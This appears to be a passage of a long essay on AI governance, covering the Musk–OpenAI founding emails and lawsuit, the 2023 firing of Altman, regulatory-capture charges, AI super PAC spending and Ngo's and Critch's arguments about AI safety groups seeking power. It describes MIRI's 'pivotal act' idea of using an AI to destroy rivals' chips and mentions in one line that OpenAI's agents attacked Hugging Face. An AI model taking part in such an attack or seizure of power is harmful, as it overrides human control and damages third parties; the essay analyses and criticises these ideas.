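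Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own more than half the shares. Brockman reported that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about a stake of 50 to 60%. According to OpenAI's post, Musk said on a call that he didn't care about the shares for himself but needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. OpenAI published the post while Musk was suing it, and included no recording or note of the call.

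Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk who advised OpenAI, wrote down what Brockman and Sutskever wanted. They might let Musk have near-full control for two or three years if he gave the company enough of his time. But they insisted on an ironclad agreement that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk found this "very annoying" and told Zilis to encourage them to go and start a company.

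His September offer was more moderate than the phrase "absolute control" suggests. He would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but he expected that to change quickly. He would appoint four directors and the other three founders would hold three seats, giving him 57% of the votes. As the board grew to perhaps 16 members, his share would fall to 25%. If all the new members opposed him and the other founders, he wrote, "we should probably lose".

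The offer's rule for adding directors mattered more than the percentages. Nobody could join the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two directors could keep a newcomer out. Musk promised that his control would fade, but his four appointees could have held the board at seven members and kept his majority for as long as he liked. He may not have noticed this, since he wrote the email after midnight and said he was "super tired".

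### "An AGI dictatorship"

On 20 September 2017, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email from himself and Brockman titled "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he didn't want that, but they wrote that his behaviour in the talks had convinced them that such control was "extremely important" to him. They said he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, although he also said he hated the job.

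Brockman and Sutskever reminded Musk that OpenAI existed "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They said that he feared Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create one and that they shared this fear, so it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016* attributes the words about Hassabis to Musk, but they are Brockman and Sutskever's description of his fear.

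They also had doubts about Altman. They didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and his stated reasons had changed. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals.

They also criticised themselves for not pressing Musk about control. They had held back because they expected their shares to pay off in two or three years. Founders rarely admit in writing that money weakened their judgement, and this admission makes the rest of the email more credible.

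Musk replied nine minutes later that this was "the final straw". He said they could start something on their own or carry on with OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would not fund it until they firmly committed to stay. Otherwise he would be "a fool" paying for them to create a startup. He did not answer the accusation about control, but he had a point about the funding, because he had given tens of millions of dollars to a charity whose staff were now negotiating over shares.

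Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit, but according to Zilis, he said privately that he had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever and found their messages childish at times. He wanted ten days away to decide how much he could work with them. Transformer titled its article on the emails *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. None of the founders fully trusted the others, even though all of them said they were trying to prevent the same disaster.

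### How Musk left

The founders still had to raise the money. In January 2018 they considered selling a cryptocurrency, but some of OpenAI's safety staff objected and Musk refused to support it. Later that month Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher working for Musk at Tesla, noted that Google had submitted 83 papers to a leading conference, compared with 20 to 30 from each of the top universities. He thought OpenAI was burning cash and could not compete with Google with its current funding. He suggested attaching it to Tesla, whose car sales could pay for the research.

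Musk agreed entirely. He wrote that Tesla was the only path that could even hope to compete with Google, and that even then the chance was small. Brockman preferred to expand OpenAI and keep what he called "the moral high ground", which meant trying to remain a nonprofit and refusing to risk the world in a close race. OpenAI says that its staff did not want to work at Tesla. Musk resigned on 20 February 2018 and told the staff that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla instead. In December he wrote that OpenAI had a 0% chance of mattering without a dramatic change in its execution and resources.

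In March 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Altman sent Musk the announcement in advance. When the news came out, Musk asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the new company. Musk also turned down offers of shares. In October 2022, after a report that OpenAI might be worth $20 billion, Musk texted Altman, "This is a bait and switch".

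### The board that fired Altman

The new company's investors had agreed that its mission came before their profits, and the nonprofit's board could dismiss its chief executive. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman: Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day.

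Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision minutes before the public did. It offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Sutskever signed it too, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Many employees had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and they stood to lose that deal if the company collapsed.

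Altman returned within five days. Toner and McCauley lost their seats, and both later testified about Altman's dismissal at Musk's trial, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

The directors explained their decision only later. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had not told the board in advance about the launch of ChatGPT or about his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In a deposition for Musk's suit, Sutskever confirmed that he had written the directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board, and OpenAI published only a summary of its findings. WilmerHale attributed Altman's firing to a breakdown of trust, not a dispute over product safety or the pace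 of development, and concluded that his conduct did not require his removal.

The directors said they couldn't rely on what Altman told them, which is a serious problem for any board and a worse one if the company might build AGI. So the episode was not simply a fight between caution and greed, as many people assumed at the time. The employees' letter does little to clear Altman, because its signers had money at stake and, partly through the directors' fault, had seen none of the evidence.

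In 2017, Musk told Brockman and Sutskever that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed because they thought the company would matter more than any individual once it was on track to build AGI. In 2023, the staff's ability to leave was decisive. The directors had the legal right to fire Altman, but the staff could take their knowledge to Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority. Toner reportedly told executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission, but destroying it would mostly have moved its work to Microsoft.

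OpenAI's employees could defeat the board because the company still needed them. If AI did most of the research, whoever controlled the company's computers would probably win a dispute like this one, whether that was the board or the chief executive it was trying to remove.

DeepMind's founders had already lost a less public struggle with Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, so that no single company would control very powerful AI, and that Google had refused. The founders had sold DeepMind to Google, which was paying for its research.

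### Musk's suit

Musk sued OpenAI in a California court in early 2024, withdrew the case, and sued again in federal court that August. In February 2025 a group he led offered $97.4 billion for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit, and the board refused. His lawyers said he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI stopped its conversion into a more conventional company.

The three-week trial began in Oakland in spring 2026. Musk argued that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit into a business and had enriched themselves unjustly, with Microsoft's help. He wanted Altman removed and OpenAI's 2025 restructuring undone. He also asked for $150 billion to go to a charitable trust, according to Fortune (2026). An expert witness for Musk traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, according to Schrager, who covered the trial for the Daily Journal.

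Much of the argument was about motive. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying a shared vision, while Altman accused him of trying to hobble OpenAI to benefit his own AI company. Altman testified that he had worried about Musk's attempts to gain more control. OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that Musk himself had proposed a for-profit company, provided he controlled it. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026), they also argued that his donations came with no conditions and that OpenAI had restructured because it needed to compete with Google DeepMind.

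On 18 May, nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. According to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, he had three years to bring the claim about the charity and two years for unjust enrichment. Musk said that he grasped the full extent of OpenAI's transformation only in 2023. That is hard to accept, at least for the broad outline, because the emails show that he read about the for-profit company in March 2019 and asked only that Altman keep his name clear of it. He could still argue that the 2019 company, a subsidiary with capped profits, was very different from what OpenAI later became.

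The jurors never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, because they found that the claims had been filed too late and had been instructed to stop there. Their verdict was advisory, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once. The court's decision supports neither the claim by OpenAI's lawyer that the suit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor" nor Musk's claim that Altman and Brockman had plainly stolen a charity and that the only question was when.

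Musk promised to appeal, but other parts of the case were unfinished, so he first asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026) reports that, as of 10 August, she had not done so and he had not filed a notice of appeal. MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) covers a separate case, in which Musk's company filed an appeal in July.

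The remaining claims in the main case are about competition. Musk and xAI say that OpenAI discouraged its investors from funding rivals, and that OpenAI and Microsoft used exclusive deals to keep technology and computing power from rivals. The judge doubted these claims because competition in AI is fierce, but she asked for fuller arguments. OpenAI has countersued for unfair competition and interference with its business. In July the judge appointed a mediator to try to settle all the disputes together.

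### Ambition, fear, money and rivalry

Musk's demands in 2017 are the best evidence of personal ambition. He wanted most of the shares, the top job and initial control of a project that he thought might decide the future. Altman wanted the top job too and couldn't explain why to his co-founders' satisfaction. But both men seem to have cared much more about control than about money. Musk refused shares that would have become very valuable, and Altman told him in 2022 that he had never owned any.

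A commenter on the email collection suggested that people with this kind of ambition, who believe they can do the most important thing better than anyone else, will find reasons to start their own project and will seldom consider joining someone else's to improve it. Musk's one proposal for a merger would have put OpenAI inside Tesla, which he ran. OpenAI announced in 2019 that it would merge with an organisation that shared its values if that would avoid a race, but it has never done so. But OpenAI's directors reportedly asked Amodei in November 2023 to replace Altman and merge the two companies, and he declined. Someone who wanted control above all else might have accepted, although the directors were offering him a company whose staff were about to leave.

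Sincere fear that AI would end up in the wrong hands explains the 2016 messages about DeepMind better than ambition alone does. Brockman and Sutskever also took a risk that suggests they were sincere. When they sent their email, they had been close to signing an agreement that would have made them shareholders. They expected that the email might lose them both Musk and Altman, and it did end Musk's offer. But their fear did not make them want a smaller project, and they still wanted OpenAI to win.

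The need for capital is the best-documented of these motives, because people who agreed on little else agreed on it. In 2015, Musk told Brockman to announce $1 billion of funding and promised to cover whatever others didn't give. OpenAI says it raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors, according to Fortune (2024), which together is roughly an eighth of the announced sum. Musk himself said in 2018 that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year. The need for capital explains why OpenAI took investors, but not why Musk needed more than half the shares or why Altman wanted to be chief executive, since a donor or lender can finance a company without running it.

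Rivalry explains the timing of the lawsuit. Musk sued after founding xAI, a for-profit competitor that is now part of SpaceX. If he had won, the court could have removed the head of xAI's most prominent rival and disrupted that company's finances. Asking for the money to go to charity was a real concession, but a smaller one because he stood to gain so much from his competitor's trouble. Still, he didn't invent the grievance to help xAI. He sent the "bait and switch" text in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared and five months before xAI began.

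All four explanations fit much of what these people did, including hiring the best researchers, seeking billions of dollars and probably even starting a new company. A founder's sincerity therefore made less difference to the outcome than one might expect, since each new company gave the others another competitor either way.

Another commenter on the emails thought this had made things much worse, and that the founders should have refused to build what they feared. But Brockman's idea of balance has partly come true, since Google does not hold the most advanced AI alone and the leading companies are within a few months of each other. If OpenAI's founders had stayed out, Google might have moved more slowly, or it might have reached the same point later with nobody close behind. We can't tell from the emails which would have happened, but they show that the founders thought hard about Google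 having no close rival and hardly discussed whether staying out might slow it down.

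## Do calls for AI safety rules serve the companies that make them?

Regulation might disable a competitor, as Musk's lawsuit could have, but by more respectable means. Several AI companies have asked governments for safety rules. Their critics accuse them of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

### Baptists and bootleggers

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the best-known version of the charge in June 2023. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) borrows a comparison economists make with Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they believed drink was ruining society, and bootleggers profited from it because it closed their legal competitors. Andreessen argues that the Baptists in AI are people who sincerely fear a catastrophe,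 and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government allowed only a few approved companies to sell AI. He expects the bootleggers to win because, in his view, they are cynical operators and the Baptists are naive.

Andreessen says that people who believe in the danger may be right and still give cover to a cartel. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Its supporters wanted to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and those banks are now much larger. But the big banks lobbied hard against much of the law, and several had already grown by buying failing competitors in 2008, so their size is poor evidence that they shaped the law to their advantage.

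In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to an essay in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called himself "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

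Critics on the left also think the warnings serve the companies, but for a different reason. James O'Sullivan (2025), who lectures at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that talk of superintelligence turns questions about workers, surveillance and corporate accountability into abstract puzzles about the future. He writes that the companies have cast themselves as "humanity's reluctant guardians", a role that requires huge investment, minimal regulation and decisions made by a few people. He points out that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned civil rights and labour but placed its strongest requirements on the developers of very large models.

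Andreessen and O'Sullivan can't both be right about what the companies want from governments. Andreessen's view implies that the biggest companies are lobbying for strict rules, while O'Sullivan's implies that they are warning of disaster in public but trying to keep the rules light.

### How a rule could protect large companies

Some costs of regulation are about the same for every company. Suppose that lawyers, safety reports and outside tests cost $5 million a year. That would be 0.01% of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion, and 25% for a startup with revenue of $20 million. Andreessen had this in mind when he said on a podcast, quoted by Fortune (2023), that AI companies would need "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people".

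An exemption for small companies removes most of this problem. If the rule applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, the startup pays nothing. A company just over that threshold pays 1% of its revenue, still a hundred times the giant's share. The exemption therefore protects startups better than it protects the mid-sized companies most likely to challenge the leaders.

Licences are a more serious barrier, because a newcomer with plenty of money might still not get one. In May 2023, Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable models. He said smaller companies should be exempt, but any company that grew large enough to threaten OpenAI would eventually need the agency's permission. None of the state laws and bills discussed here would have required developers to get government approval before training or releasing a model.

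Large companies may also benefit if they can choose who inspects them. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers. An early version gave certified developers a defence against lawsuits over injuries their AI caused. Certification was voluntary, so small companies needed no exemption, but those that couldn't afford it would have gone without the legal protection. If developers could choose among certifiers, the certifiers would also have had a reason to be lenient.

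Another California bill from that year, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report their misconduct. This would make it harder to hide bad auditors, but it wouldn't make auditors independent of the companies that pay them. Anthropic, for example, chose Faculty as an evaluator despite having business ties to Faculty's owner.

### Who supported which law?

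If the largest companies wanted safety rules as a barrier, they have had several chances to support some.

| Proposal | Whom it spared | What the companies did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Most developers of models that cost $100 million or less to train | OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, then gave it cautious support | The governor vetoed it |
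| SB 53, California, 2025 | Companies with annual revenue of $500 million or less, from its main duties | Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI wanted companies that followed certain federal or European agreements to count as compliant | Became law |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | At first, developers below a $100 million training cost. In the final version, companies with revenue of $500 million or less, from its main duties | Clark criticised the first version. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final one | Became law |
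| Federal ban on enforcing state AI laws, 2025 | Every AI company, from most state AI rules for ten years | Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft lobbied for it. Anthropic opposed it | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |

SB 1047 is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's account. Its cost threshold exempted nearly every startup. The bill would have bound the companies he calls bootleggers, and most of them opposed it. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Musk supported the bill, although it would probably have covered xAI too.

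Anthropic asked California to amend its AI safety bill so that it punished companies for disasters instead of policing their precautions in advance, and to drop a planned regulator. The legislature accepted much of this, and Amodei then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The changes made the bill less strict for every company it covered, so a company trying to keep out competitors would have had little reason to ask for them. They are evidence against that selfish motive, but they are compatible with Anthropic wanting lighter rules for itself.

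The opponents' best argument concerned open-weight models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't monitor or withdraw the copies, so a duty to prevent misuse is harder for that developer to meet than for a company that keeps its model on its own servers. Meta published its models, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly did not. Startups that built on Meta's models might have suffered too, even if they were far below the bill's threshold. The legislature limited the duty to shut down a dangerous model to copies under the developer's control, but that removed only part of the problem. The bill could still favour closed models over open ones, even if it was fair between large and small companies.

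SB 53 was an easier test of Anthropic's sincerity. It mainly requires large developers to publish safety policies, follow them and report serious incidents. Anthropic already published such a policy, so the law required little change from it and may have required more from competitors with weaker policies. Amodei replied to Sacks that the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. This is a good reply to the claim that Anthropic was using the law to crush startups, but it doesn't rule out an advantage over other large companies.

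Anthropic's response to the RAISE Act was roughly the opposite of what Sacks would predict. In June 2025, Clark complained that the bill could impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor violations and so endanger smaller companies. Its sponsor in the state assembly, Alex Bores, answered that it applied only to the largest developers. Clark may have been worried about small companies, or he may have used them as a convenient argument against fines that Anthropic might have to pay. Governor Kathy Hochul then rewrote the bill to resemble SB 53 and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, which is very little for companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single model.

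### One national rule

In 2025, the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the measure that July. In December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal state laws.

Supporters of a national rule reasonably argue that fifty sets of requirements cost more to follow than one, and that the extra cost falls hardest on startups without a legal department. Many state AI laws cover matters such as hiring or chatbots and apply to much smaller companies than SB 53 does. But Congress could cancel the state laws without replacing them with anything comparable, which would suit the largest companies. Amodei opposed the ten-year ban for this reason and asked for a federal transparency standard.

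OpenAI wants only the federal government to regulate AI, while Anthropic has supported the AI laws in California and New York, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). By 2026, the disagreement had spread to election campaigns.

### Who paid for the campaigns?

Most of the money went through super PACs, American campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections. Leading the Future, the largest AI network, started in August 2025 and wants a single national framework that would override stronger state laws. Federal filings listed in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* show that Andreessen and his co-founder Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million. The network also has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors.

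OpenAI says it is independent of the network, but its global policy chief was reportedly involved in planning it, according to the Los Angeles Times. Meta has its own groups for state elections. It planned to put $20 million into one in California and $45 million into another, according to the newspaper's *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

The rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. The company says in its July announcement that neither gift may be used to influence an election (Anthropic (2026)). Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* notes that many people had assumed otherwise.

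Even with the restriction, Anthropic's money can allow the nonprofit to spend more on election campaigns. A nonprofit of this kind can't make campaigning its main activity, which is usually interpreted to mean that campaigning must stay below half of its spending. If it spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it can spend nearly as much of other donors' money on campaigns. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei also gave $1 million directly to the network. Anthropic executives and employees provided much of the $3.4 million that one of the network's super PACs raised in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

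By its own count, Public First spent more than $63 million on the 2026 elections, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Tech Influence Watch, an independent tracker, counted only $79 million from AI super PACs (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). That count covers only House and Senate races, and Leading the Future also spent over $2 million on the Florida governor's race. By either count, both the campaign for stricter rules and its opponents had tens of millions of dollars, much of it from people whose fortunes depend on AI.

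### New York's 12th district

The most expensive fight was over Bores, who ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Outside groups spent more than $40 million in all, making the race the costliest House primary of the 2026 elections, according to Sataua. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech, Lasher said he wouldn't take his cues from either company, according to Fortune (2026).

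The simplest reading is that investors and an OpenAI executive wanted to punish Bores for sponsoring a law they disliked, and that Anthropic's allies wanted to protect him. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* also mentions a more cynical reading, in which the companies were fighting over which of them would influence future laws. The spending alone doesn't show which reading is right, because Anthropic's allies would have backed Bores either way.

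Lasher had co-sponsored the New York safety bill, so Leading the Future didn't get a friendlier winner. But Mukunda, a Bloomberg columnist, argues that the spending may have worked, because every American politician now knows that the industry will pay millions to defeat someone it dislikes. Super PACs can also win without persuading anyone about AI. Leading the Future, for example, planned to run advertisements about the economy and immigration that need not mention AI.

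By November, the threat looked weaker. Leading the Future and a closely linked group spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, but her opponent won after calling her "Data Center Darline" (Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Forty-one of the network's 48 candidates won seats in Congress, but many were running in safe districts. Ten of Public First's 17 won, including Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53. Brockman cancelled a second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested about the Bores race, according to NDTV Profit.

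Leading the Future may still get much of what it wants, because blocking a law is easier than passing one. Its spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Companies that prefer light rules can benefit from deadlock without majority support.

### Warnings from outside the companies

Andreessen says that identifying people's interests is not enough and that their arguments deserve an answer on the merits. But later in the same essay he dismisses AI safety researchers as people "paid to be doomers". Judging people by their financial interests would count against him too. In a post, his firm, a16z, gives the bootleggers charge as the reason for its political programme and says it wants to protect new companies from established ones. The firm invests in startups but also owns a large stake in OpenAI.

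Some of the best-known warnings come from people who don't run AI companies. Yoshua Bengio, a university researcher whose work helped make modern AI possible, supported SB 1047. So did Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google the year before to speak freely about the dangers of AI. More than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter supporting the bill, including people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, whose employers opposed it. Those employees' financial stake gave them a reason to keep quiet.

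A warning can also be both profitable and true. A company that sells smoke alarms benefits when people fear fires, but the danger of fire is real. If an Anthropic executive says that AI might help someone make a biological weapon, researchers can check the claim by testing what the models can do. The executive's motives are a good reason to have someone outside the company run the tests.

Tobacco and oil companies hid or played down the harm their products did, while the leaders of AI companies say publicly that theirs might kill everyone. This weakens the comparison critics sometimes make between these industries, including in an ITWeb opinion piece. The piece's better point is that companies can shape regulation without writing it, by influencing which risks get attention and whose expertise counts. A legislature that relies on AI companies to explain the danger may neglect harms the companies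 would rather not discuss.

A slowdown could also be profitable. The Breakthrough Journal mentions the suspicion that recent calls to slow AI development come from companies that want relief from enormous spending. If several competitors agreed to build less, each could save money without falling behind, as in a cartel. Amodei's proposal for industry coordination could have that effect even if his motive was fear.

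### What lobbying would confirm the charge?

The behaviour of most of the largest companies fits O'Sullivan's account better than Andreessen's, and OpenAI is the clearest case. Altman called for licensing in 2023, but *Time* reported a month later that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to keep its general-purpose models out of the strictest category of the EU's AI Act. The company then opposed SB 1047, and its president spent money to elect opponents of state regulation. But O'Sullivan's account does not easily explain Anthropic, which supported state laws that bind it and opposed the attempt to suspend them.

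Andreessen's version would look much stronger if a large company lobbied to lower the size thresholds, or asked for licences that existing developers would receive automatically. It would also gain support if a company backed duties that only open-weight developers would find hard to meet, without evidence that open-weight models were more dangerous. So far, the exemptions in SB 53 and the RAISE Act are evidence against it.

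Anthropic's support for rules it already followed can't show much about its motives. A better test would be whether it supports a law giving outside evaluators a permanent right to work inside the largest companies and publish what they find, because Anthropic can now end METR's access whenever it likes. Its support for large fines, or for a duty to disclose models that a company uses only internally, would also be a better test. If Anthropic spent its money and influence on a law like that, with small developers exempt, the charge that it seeks regulatory capture would be hard to sustain. If it supported only transparency rules and resisted outsiders' right to publish, Sacks would have a stronger case than he had in 2025.

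## Are AI safety groups seeking power?

Both companies and groups with no AI to sell have lobbied over AI laws. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, co-sponsored SB 1047 through its lobbying arm, and other such groups have briefed legislators in Washington and London. Rules about who may build AI are a form of control, and people can want that control without wanting to sell AI.

### Ngo's argument

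Ngo made three claims about this in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*. He began with the claim that the AI safety community is structurally power-seeking, which he was careful to separate from selfishness. Among his examples were that its members:

- raise a lot of money and seek influence inside governments and companies
- try to control how AI systems get their values
- favour people who worry about AI risk when they hand out jobs and grants
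- try to keep research and model weights from being released
- recruit students, some of them still at school.

Every group that gets anything done seeks power to some degree. Ngo thought the safety community did so more than most advocacy groups, for reasons that are often to its credit. Its members judge actions by their consequences, and power helps with almost any goal. They believe that time is short and that the rest of the world will act too late, so somebody needs a central plan. They have also concentrated on persuading elites with similar motives. In the comments, Ngo added that the community had grown very fast.

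He also claimed that society resists people who gather power, whatever their reasons. He thought this explained some of the hostility to billionaire philanthropy, the news stories that treat AI safety as a conspiracy, and AI ethics researchers' common question about "whose values" an AI will have.

Finally, he expected the struggle to get harder. Few people fought over control of AI when few thought it mattered. As more people come to think it does, those who are very good at winning power struggles will join in. Early influence could then prove very valuable, or its holders could lose it to these more skilled competitors.

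Ngo suggested that safety groups put more effort into legitimacy, by informing the public and building mechanisms that stop power from concentrating. He also wanted them to give more weight to decision-makers' competence and less to whether they already worry about AI, since the evidence will eventually worry anyone sensible. This second suggestion depends on the evidence arriving early enough. If AI went from useful to uncontrollable within a few months, a capable minister who had ignored the danger would have little time to learn about it.

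He later added that the most important advice in practice might be to stop believing that it is your job to "ensure" that AI goes well. Anyone who believes this has to control everyone who might spoil the plan. When those people resist, the believer becomes more worried and tries to control them more.

### Is the charge fair?

Ngo added a note that he worked at OpenAI only after commenters complained. They pointed out that his employer was seeking far more power than any safety group, and that much of what he called power-seeking was people trying to stop companies like his. One compared him to a tobacco company employee advising anti-smoking campaigners. The advice might be good, but readers should know where it comes from. Ngo has since resigned, and Hsu's *Dreamers and Doomers* introduces him as an independent researcher. His criticism has become harsher since he left, so OpenAI's interests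 are unlikely to explain it.

Other commenters doubted the comparison with other movements. One asked whether Ngo was sure that the Sierra Club, the Fabian Society or the Mont Pelerin Society sought less power than AI safety groups. He said he wasn't sure, but thought so because of the features he had listed. Nobody in the discussion measured how much power any of the groups sought. The Fabians seem quite similar to AI safety groups, since they deliberately spread their ideas through the British governing class. The Gates Foundation still gets a lot done while collecting billionaires' money and lobbying dozens of governments, so backlash doesn't always stop groups that gather power.

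A commenter who helps run Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, objected that the safety community isn't one body. He argued that Lightcone tries to inform people rather than gain power, and that Open Philanthropy is barred from funding it. Ngo replied that this was like an Episcopalian denying any connection with the Baptists. The differences matter to members but look small from outside, and factions that quarrel can still push for the same policies. He agreed that Lightcone sought less power than most. The funding ban is better evidence of division than Ngo acknowledged, but it also shows how much power one donor has over the movement.

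The two sides also disagreed about what causes the backlash. Ngo blamed safety advocates' attacks on open-weight models for turning effective accelerationism, a loose group of online enthusiasts for faster technological progress, into an organised political force. Others thought that people who want the fastest possible progress would have fought any serious regulation. Andreessen's firm also had money at stake, so more tactful safety groups would probably still have faced a well-funded opponent. A later reviewer gave Ngo's post a score of zero because, in their opinion, any issue that becomes prominent in American politics will polarise people unless the electoral system changes, however cooperative its advocates are.

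### The pivotal act

MIRI produced the plan that comes closest to justifying the suspicion. In 2004 Yudkowsky wanted an AI that would work out humanity's extrapolated wishes and carry them out. By about 2016, according to a comment on Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), MIRI was moving towards a more limited AI that could perform a "pivotal act". In a pivotal act, a careful group uses a powerful AI once to stop everyone else from building a more dangerous one, which gives humanity time to solve the remaining problems. Yudkowsky's usual example was an AI that destroys the world's graphics processors, the chips AI runs on, though he said this was only a stand-in for the real act.

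MIRI's defenders say it never wanted to replace governments or run the world. One critic answered that such a plan would begin as terrorism by ordinary standards, and might then have to become an insurrection because the group's own government would try to seize the AI. A defender replied that being able to take over the world is different from doing it. That is true, but this ability is what Bostrom meant by a decisive strategic advantage, and outsiders would have only the group's word about how it would use it.

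Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who had worked at MIRI, argued that planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone can carry it out. Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, sets out the reasoning he had heard from dozens of people, at least a dozen of whom were serious:

1. Artificial general intelligence could wipe out humanity if its builders don't align it very carefully.
2. If the first careful group lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an AI that does so.
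3. The careful group should therefore use its own AI to destroy the other projects' hardware.

Critch largely accepted the first two steps but rejected the conclusion, because the group doesn't have to act alone. Before it has such an AI, it will probably develop other capabilities that surprise people, and it can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger was real. Those outsiders can then help regulate AI.

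He also described what the plan would do to the group. It would have to hire people who could tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, and who would find it hard to work with other institutions. As the group grew, its members would start to suspect each other. Departing staff would tell competitors that the group was prepared to attack their property, which would frighten the competitors and make them race harder. If the group did get a powerful AI, it would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop it.

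Critch objected to AI developers planning to build and own an emergency means of destroying AI hardware, not to humanity having one. His follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, suggests that many people and institutions could change humanity's course together, which would require more coordination but involve less extreme risks.

Commenters defended the pivotal act by arguing that nothing milder would work. People who favour one usually imagine a world in which most institutions don't care about the danger. One commenter wrote that telling these people it is the United Nations' job is no use if they have no way to make the United Nations care. Another thought most supporters would admit that the plan was unlikely to succeed, but that they considered regulation even less likely to.

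Events since 2022 give Critch some support, since outsiders evidently do respond when they see what AI can do. California and New York have passed safety laws, and six companies signed the White House Accord after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But the laws mostly require disclosure, the accord is voluntary, and neither would stop anyone from building superintelligence. Someone who expected governments to fail could cite these same measures as examples of that failure.

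A pivotal act might still fail, even though the alternatives are weak. The group would need an AI strong enough to disable every rival and reliable enough to do nothing else. It would also have to finish before a competitor sabotaged the project or a government took it over.

### MIRI asks for a ban

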